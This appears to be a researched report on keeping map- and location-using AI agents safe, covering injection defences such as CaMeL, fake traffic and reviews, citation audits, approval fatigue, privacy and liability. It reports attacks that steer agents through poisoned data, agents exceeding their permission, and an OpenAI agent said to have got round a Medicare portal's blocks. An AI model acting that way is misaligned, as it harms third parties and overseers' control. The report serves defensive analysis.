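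If an agent loses its messaging tool only after reading a stranger's email and then the user's calendar, it could already have followed an instruction in the email to send the calendar to someone else.

This restriction makes some tasks impossible. An agent that has read the reviews can no longer book the café it has chosen. The host could hand the choice to a person, or to a separate program that accepts only a place ID and a time. Dongol also notes that a system is perfectly secure by this definition if it refuses every tool call, so developers have to measure how many tasks the agent still completes.

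### A traffic jam made of phones

In 2020, the artist Simon Weckert pulled a cart of 99 smartphones, all running Google Maps, through the streets of Berlin. In his video, the streets he walked along turn red on the map, and Digital Trends reported that Google Maps rerouted drivers to avoid the false jam. Weckert confirmed to Android Authority that the stunt was real (*One year, 99 phones*, 2020). Google may have improved its checks since then, but live traffic maps still depend on data from phones and vehicles that the map company doesn't control.

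CaMeL wouldn't have helped an agent that requested a route through those streets. Suppose somebody creates a false jam on the road to Port Ansel at 4:15, raising the reported driving time from 90 to 130 minutes. The planning model has written a sensible program that goes ahead with the trip if the drive takes at most 105 minutes and otherwise cancels dinner. The route tool returns 130, and the interpreter correctly records that the number came from Google. Every tool call follows the plan and satisfies every rule, so CaMeL lets the program cancel dinner.

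Untrusted data can't add a step to the program, but it can determine which existing steps run, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call *branch steering*. An agent has to let data affect its plan this way, because a real traffic jam should also change the plan. CaMeL checks where a number came from and where it may go, but it can't check whether the number is true.

Fake reviews work the same way. If the reviews falsely describe the Gull Rock Café as quiet, the reader answers "yes" and the program sends the invitation. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a separate model process each review and return only ratings in fixed categories. This stops an instruction in one review from affecting the others, but somebody who wants a better rating can simply write a glowing review. If a café has 40 honest reviews averaging 3.6 stars and its owner adds 20 fake ones with five stars, the average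 rises to

(40 × 3.6 + 20 × 5) / 60 = 4.07

The competition and LivePI tested planted instructions, so their results don't show whether models discount fake reviews or listings. In the related tests described earlier, some models were more likely to accept false claims when several outlets repeated them, and small models usually accepted a wrong tool result. Such models could treat twenty fake reviews in different words as twenty independent opinions. An agent that receives only a summary can't check for signs of fraud that a map provider can look for, such as many reviews from new accounts in one week.

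An agent can compare sources that are hard to fake together. Suppose three traffic providers give driving times of 90, 92 and 130 minutes, the last because of a false jam. The false jam raises the average to 104 minutes but has little effect on the median, which is 92. This works only if the providers don't share the manipulated data. The median can also hide a real jam that only one provider has detected, so that the user expects a 92-minute drive and arrives late.

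## How can people check and limit what the agent does?

An agent can report a false traffic figure even when it makes every tool call correctly. People therefore need to be able to trace what the agent tells them back to its source. They also need limits on what the agent can do, in case nobody notices a mistake.

### Tracing a sentence to its source

*Provenance* is the record of which source a statement came from and when the agent retrieved it. Google's built-in Maps grounding returns part of this record with each answer. Firebase, Google's toolkit for app developers, describes two lists. One, groundingChunks, holds the sources, and the other, groundingSupports, connects stretches of the answer to them. For the invented answer "Dinner ends at 9 pm. The terrace is quiet.", the lists might look like this in simplified form:

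```json
{
  "groundingChunks": [
    {"maps": {"placeId": "places/ChIJ-invented-cafe"}}
  ],
  "groundingSupports": [
    {"segment": {"endIndex": 20}, "groundingChunkIndices": [0]}
  ]
}
```

The first sentence ends at character 20, and the 0 refers to the first source in the list, so the app's code inserts a link to that source at character 20. If an answer needs several links, the code inserts the last one first, because each insertion shifts the text after it. No entry covers the second sentence, so the app has no source to show for the quiet terrace.

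With the separate agent tools, the developer has to connect each sentence to its source. Google's *Maps Experience agent tools text attribution guidelines* describe an attribution for each place and route, and others for weather, air quality and pollen. Each contains a title and, where applicable, a link. The developer's own model writes the final text later, so the software has to record which result each sentence used.

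Google requires developers to show sources immediately after the text they support, viewable within one interaction, such as a tap. A voice app must show them on a companion screen beside a word-for-word record of the conversation, and must tell users they are there. A driver who hears an estimate of "ninety minutes" can't safely check its sources on that screen until the car has stopped.

A link also doesn't prove that the sentence matches the source, and Google tells developers to verify the model's answer for this reason. Nor does the attribution show whether a driving time includes traffic. For the coast trip, the host could keep a fuller record:

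| Statement | Where it came from | Retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| 130 minutes | compute_routes, live traffic on | 4:15 pm |
| 60% chance of rain | lookup_weather, Port Ansel, 6 to 7 pm | 4:15 pm |
| Open until 9 pm | search_places, AI-written summary | 4:15 pm, date of last confirmation unknown |

The app could then write "130 minutes in current traffic, checked at 4:15" in the answer itself.

### Do citations support the claims, and do people open them?

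Much of the recent evidence comes from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above ordinary search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. This includes 4.1% that the pages contradicted or conflicted with; the text the researchers could retrieve didn't address the other unsupported claims. Claims that cited more credible sources weren't noticeably more faithful to them.

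Other systems had done much worse. Xu and colleagues describe a 2025 evaluation of language models with web access in which between 50% and 90% of statements lacked full support from the cited sources.

Health questions also produced worse results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,611 health questions on Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited page supported only 56.7% of cited statements. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. Of the summaries for high-risk questions, 17.6% had no sources, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions. The two audits used different questions and judged support differently, so they don't show that the summaries got worse between spring and autumn.

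Agnoli and colleagues also found that a summary's accuracy was unrelated to how well its citations supported it. A cited page can support a false claim. For example, a map answer could cite a listing that shows last year's opening hours. A true claim can also carry the wrong link.

Few people open the sources. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, studied the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 for the Pew Research Center. People clicked on a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. If 1,000 answers each contained one claim, 11% of the claims lacked support, and people opened sources 1% of the time whether or not the claim was supported, they would open the source for about one of the 110 unsupported claims.

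People click source links a little more when they have a reason to check. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even then, the click rate was only about 12% for ChatGPT, which had the highest engagement, although the students mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. The group was tiny, and cursor movement is only a rough sign of attention. Still, source links seem more useful for investigating a mistake than for protecting someone about to drive to the coast, who is better served by seeing the time and the traffic setting without clicking.

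### Limits on what the agent can do

A developer can also limit the damage from a wrong answer. The usual limits stop different things:

| Limit | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tools | Bookings, messages and purchases | The agent reads or reveals private data | The user has to finish the job |
| Narrow credentials | Use of an account outside the permitted scope | Misuse within the scope | More setup for each service |
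| List of permitted websites | Contact with any other site | Misuse of a permitted site | Useful sites may be missing |
| Spending cap | Large or repeated charges | Small purchases nobody wanted | Some legitimate purchases fail |
| Confirmation | Actions the user recognises as wrong | Actions that look harmless | Time and attention |
| Log | Nothing by itself | Anything, until somebody reads it | Storage, and a record of the user's movements |

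Spending caps matter even for an agent that only reads data. Google allows 300 route requests per minute for each project. At the Pro price of 1.4 cents per request, an agent stuck in a loop could spend $4.20 a minute, or about $250 an hour before volume discounts. Google suggests budget alerts, but an alert only warns the developer and doesn't stop the agent. If the host stops the agent after 50 map calls on one question, those calls cost at most 70 cents.

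People can replay a run only if the log contains the question, the model version, the rest of the context, and every tool call and result. Replaying the stored results can show whether the agent misread a correct forecast or received a wrong one. Requesting the forecast again can't show this, because the service will return a newer one. The replay may still differ from the original run, since a model can generate different words from the same context.

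### Approval fatigue

Asking users to confirm before the agent books something or sends a message is the limit they notice most, and it depends on them paying attention. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

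Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day that included a trip to the airport. Seven of the agent's 18 actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the user. A third group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

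| | Asked every time | Screened by a model | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who saw every action still approved about 40% of the overreach. That figure includes a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most of them probably found helpful. Excluding the call, they approved 32%. No real money or messages were at stake, so people might be more careful with their own.

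The standing rules did worst because people set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", then approved two thirds of the overreach that the agent asked about. The other limits in the table wouldn't have caught all the overreach either. A $50 cap would have allowed both the $12 travel insurance and the $25 lounge pass, and read-only tools would have let the agent read bank transactions and private messages.

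Better prompts help reviewers check an agent's requests. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studied requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In the paper's example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. Both the tool and the recipient are permitted, but the file's contents are not.

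They had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, with one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Original instructions and full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
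| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two rows is small enough that it could be due to chance.

In real use, far fewer than half of requests are unsafe. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and people behave as they did in the study. Replacing the short description with the consequence summary would stop about three more unsafe requests, but people would also refuse about 58 more legitimate ones and spend nearly five more hours in total. That would be worthwhile for bank transfers, but not for restaurant bookings that the user can cancel.

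Another approach is to ask the user for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that running its coding agent in a sandbox cut approval prompts by 84%, because actions inside the sandbox didn't need approval. This is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly. Some products instead ask the user to approve a whole plan at once. A trip planner could show the café, the time, the number of guests and the message to the user's sister on one screen. The host should then apply the approval only to those exact details and ask again if any change.

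A refusal can be ambiguous too. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for another route when a user denies permission. If a user stops an agent from reading a calendar, the agent may search the inbox for the same appointment. The permission prompt could therefore let the user reject the purpose as well as the tool call.

### What a location query gives away

A route request from home to Port Ansel at 4:15 pm reveals where the user lives, where they are going and roughly how long the house will be empty. The map provider receives the start, the destination and the time. A separate weather provider learns only that someone wants the forecast for Port Ansel between six and seven. The company that runs the model usually receives the most, because the conversation and all the tool results pass through the model's context. The developer may have another copy in the host's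 log.

An API key identifies the developer to the map provider, not the individual user. This gives users some privacy when thousands of people share an app, but repeated trips from the same house on weekday mornings can still point to one household. A developer can also send more data than necessary. For example, an app that uses Google's built-in grounding can attach the user's latitude and longitude to get nearby suggestions, even when the question is about another city.

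Some tools work almost as well with a less precise location. Rounding coordinates near Portland to two decimal places moves a point by at most about 700 metres, which hardly matters for a weather forecast. A route needs a more exact start, although the user could choose a nearby junction and add a minute or two to the estimated travel time.

Information about a trip stays on record until every company that holds a copy deletes it. Suppose the app deletes its log after 30 days, the model provider after 90 days and the map provider after 18 months. The trip stays on record for 18 months, even if the app's privacy page mentions only the 30 days. Google's terms require developers to ensure that the model doesn't store Google Maps content, but that rule doesn't cover the location the user sends. The word-for-word record that Google requires of voice apps can also become a history of where somebody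 asked to go.

Logs create the same conflict. A developer who removes exact coordinates after a week protects users' privacy, but can no longer replay a request if a complaint about it arrives after that.

An agent can also reveal a user's location through its actions. In Yan's experiment, one overreach action was posting publicly that the user was travelling. Of the people asked about every action, 21% approved the post, compared with 48% of those with standing rules who received the prompt.

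### Human review and the strike on Minab

On 28 February 2026, two US Tomahawk missiles hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The strike was part of a campaign that hit over 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours. Staff prepared targets with the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that combines more than 150 data sources. No published account shows that a language model chose the school, but several stages of human review failed to catch an out-of-date database entry.

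The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) draws on anonymous officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school's site had once been part of a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it as one. Commercial satellite images show walls separating the school from the base by about 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

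The officials said that some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said the company has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

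The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and no one on them reviewed the site. The officials couldn't say whether a review would have raised questions about it.

Extra reviewers add little if they all read the same outdated database entry, just as checking several weather apps adds little if they all get their forecast from one source. Someone who looked at a recent satellite image would have helped more than another person who approved the entry.

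In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release its findings on the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials said the report had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon still hadn't released it by 26 November, according to Newsweek. The account of what went wrong therefore rests on anonymous sources, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

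### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent found a way around the site's blocks. It retrieved aggregate health statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

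The agent was only asked to look something up, so this breach suggests that read-only instructions can't be relied on to prevent one. Narrow credentials wouldn't have helped either, because the agent got in without an account or password. A list of permitted websites enforced outside the model could have stopped the breach, but it would also make open-ended research much harder.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents that the government gave to parliament:

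| Date, Australian time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address for security tips |
| 11 September | Government security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told, nine days after the email |

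News of the breach took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI may have needed 54 of them to find the breach, in a review of billions of agent runs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company then took another 29 days to tell the agency, a delay it attributed to validating and investigating the facts. The last nine days passed inside the government. OpenAI had the records all along, but people can't use a log to limit harm until somebody examines it and knows whom to notify. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that, after another incident that September, OpenAI acknowledged that there was no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

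A monitor that watches an agent as it works could shorten the first delay. But in December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

### Who answers for a wrong result?

Contracts tend to shift responsibility towards whoever is closest to the decision. Google makes the developer responsible for checking the model's answer and for choosing a model that complies with Google's terms. The terms for Google Maps users have long warned that real conditions may differ from the map and that people use it at their own risk. Palantir's position on Minab is similar, since the government was primarily responsible for the data it put into Maven. People familiar with Palantir's contracts said that users of such tools often develop working assumptions that differ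 from the contract, so people may expect one party to perform a duty that the contract assigns to another.

A company may be responsible to the public for what its agent says, regardless of its contracts. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that lets an agent quote prices or make bookings should expect the same treatment, although the ruling doesn't bind courts elsewhere.

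A new European Union product liability directive counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People injured by a product will have to prove that it was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was negligent. The directive also covers property damage and loss of data, but not mere inconvenience. In the United States, the Paxson family's lawsuit over a collapsed bridge relies on older principles of negligence, under which Google's liability depends on whether it knew or should have known that its map was wrong.

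The Medicare breach raises the question of who is liable when an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter. Australian law prohibits computer intrusion, and a government taskforce is considering whether OpenAI committed an offence and whether the law is suited to AI agents. The government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027.

Technical standards could make such cases easier to decide by defining reasonable precautions. The US standards agency, NIST, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 that includes work on agents' security and identity. NIST's standards are generally voluntary, so ignoring them isn't in itself illegal, but a court could treat them as evidence of what a careful developer would have done.

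### More autonomy or more checks?

One argument for giving the agent more autonomy is that people have limited attention. In Yan's experiment, a model referred all seven overreach actions to the user with only 10 prompts per person, and people blocked nearly as many of those actions as when they had to decide on all 18 actions. Prompts that nobody reads offer little protection, and they can shift blame to the user for clicking "allow". In a car, a prompt can also be dangerous. If a road closes ahead, most drivers would want the agent to find another route without asking.

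One reason for more checks is that agents can harm people other than their users. Nobody at Medicare agreed to an OpenAI test, and a user who approves a message can't consent for the person whose private details are in it. Many errors also produce no warning, so an agent that seems to have worked well for months may be unreliable. A single flaw in a popular agent can affect thousands of people before anybody reports it.

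Developers can resolve much of this disagreement by sorting actions by whether the user can undo them and who they could harm. An agent can look up routes and forecasts freely within a spending cap, and reserve a table that the user can cancel for free. It should ask the user before paying for a non-refundable room or telling other people where the user is. Actions that look reversible but aren't are harder to handle, such as cancelling a reservation for the last table on a Friday evening. When the agent asks for approval to cancel, it should warn the user that they probably won't get the table back.
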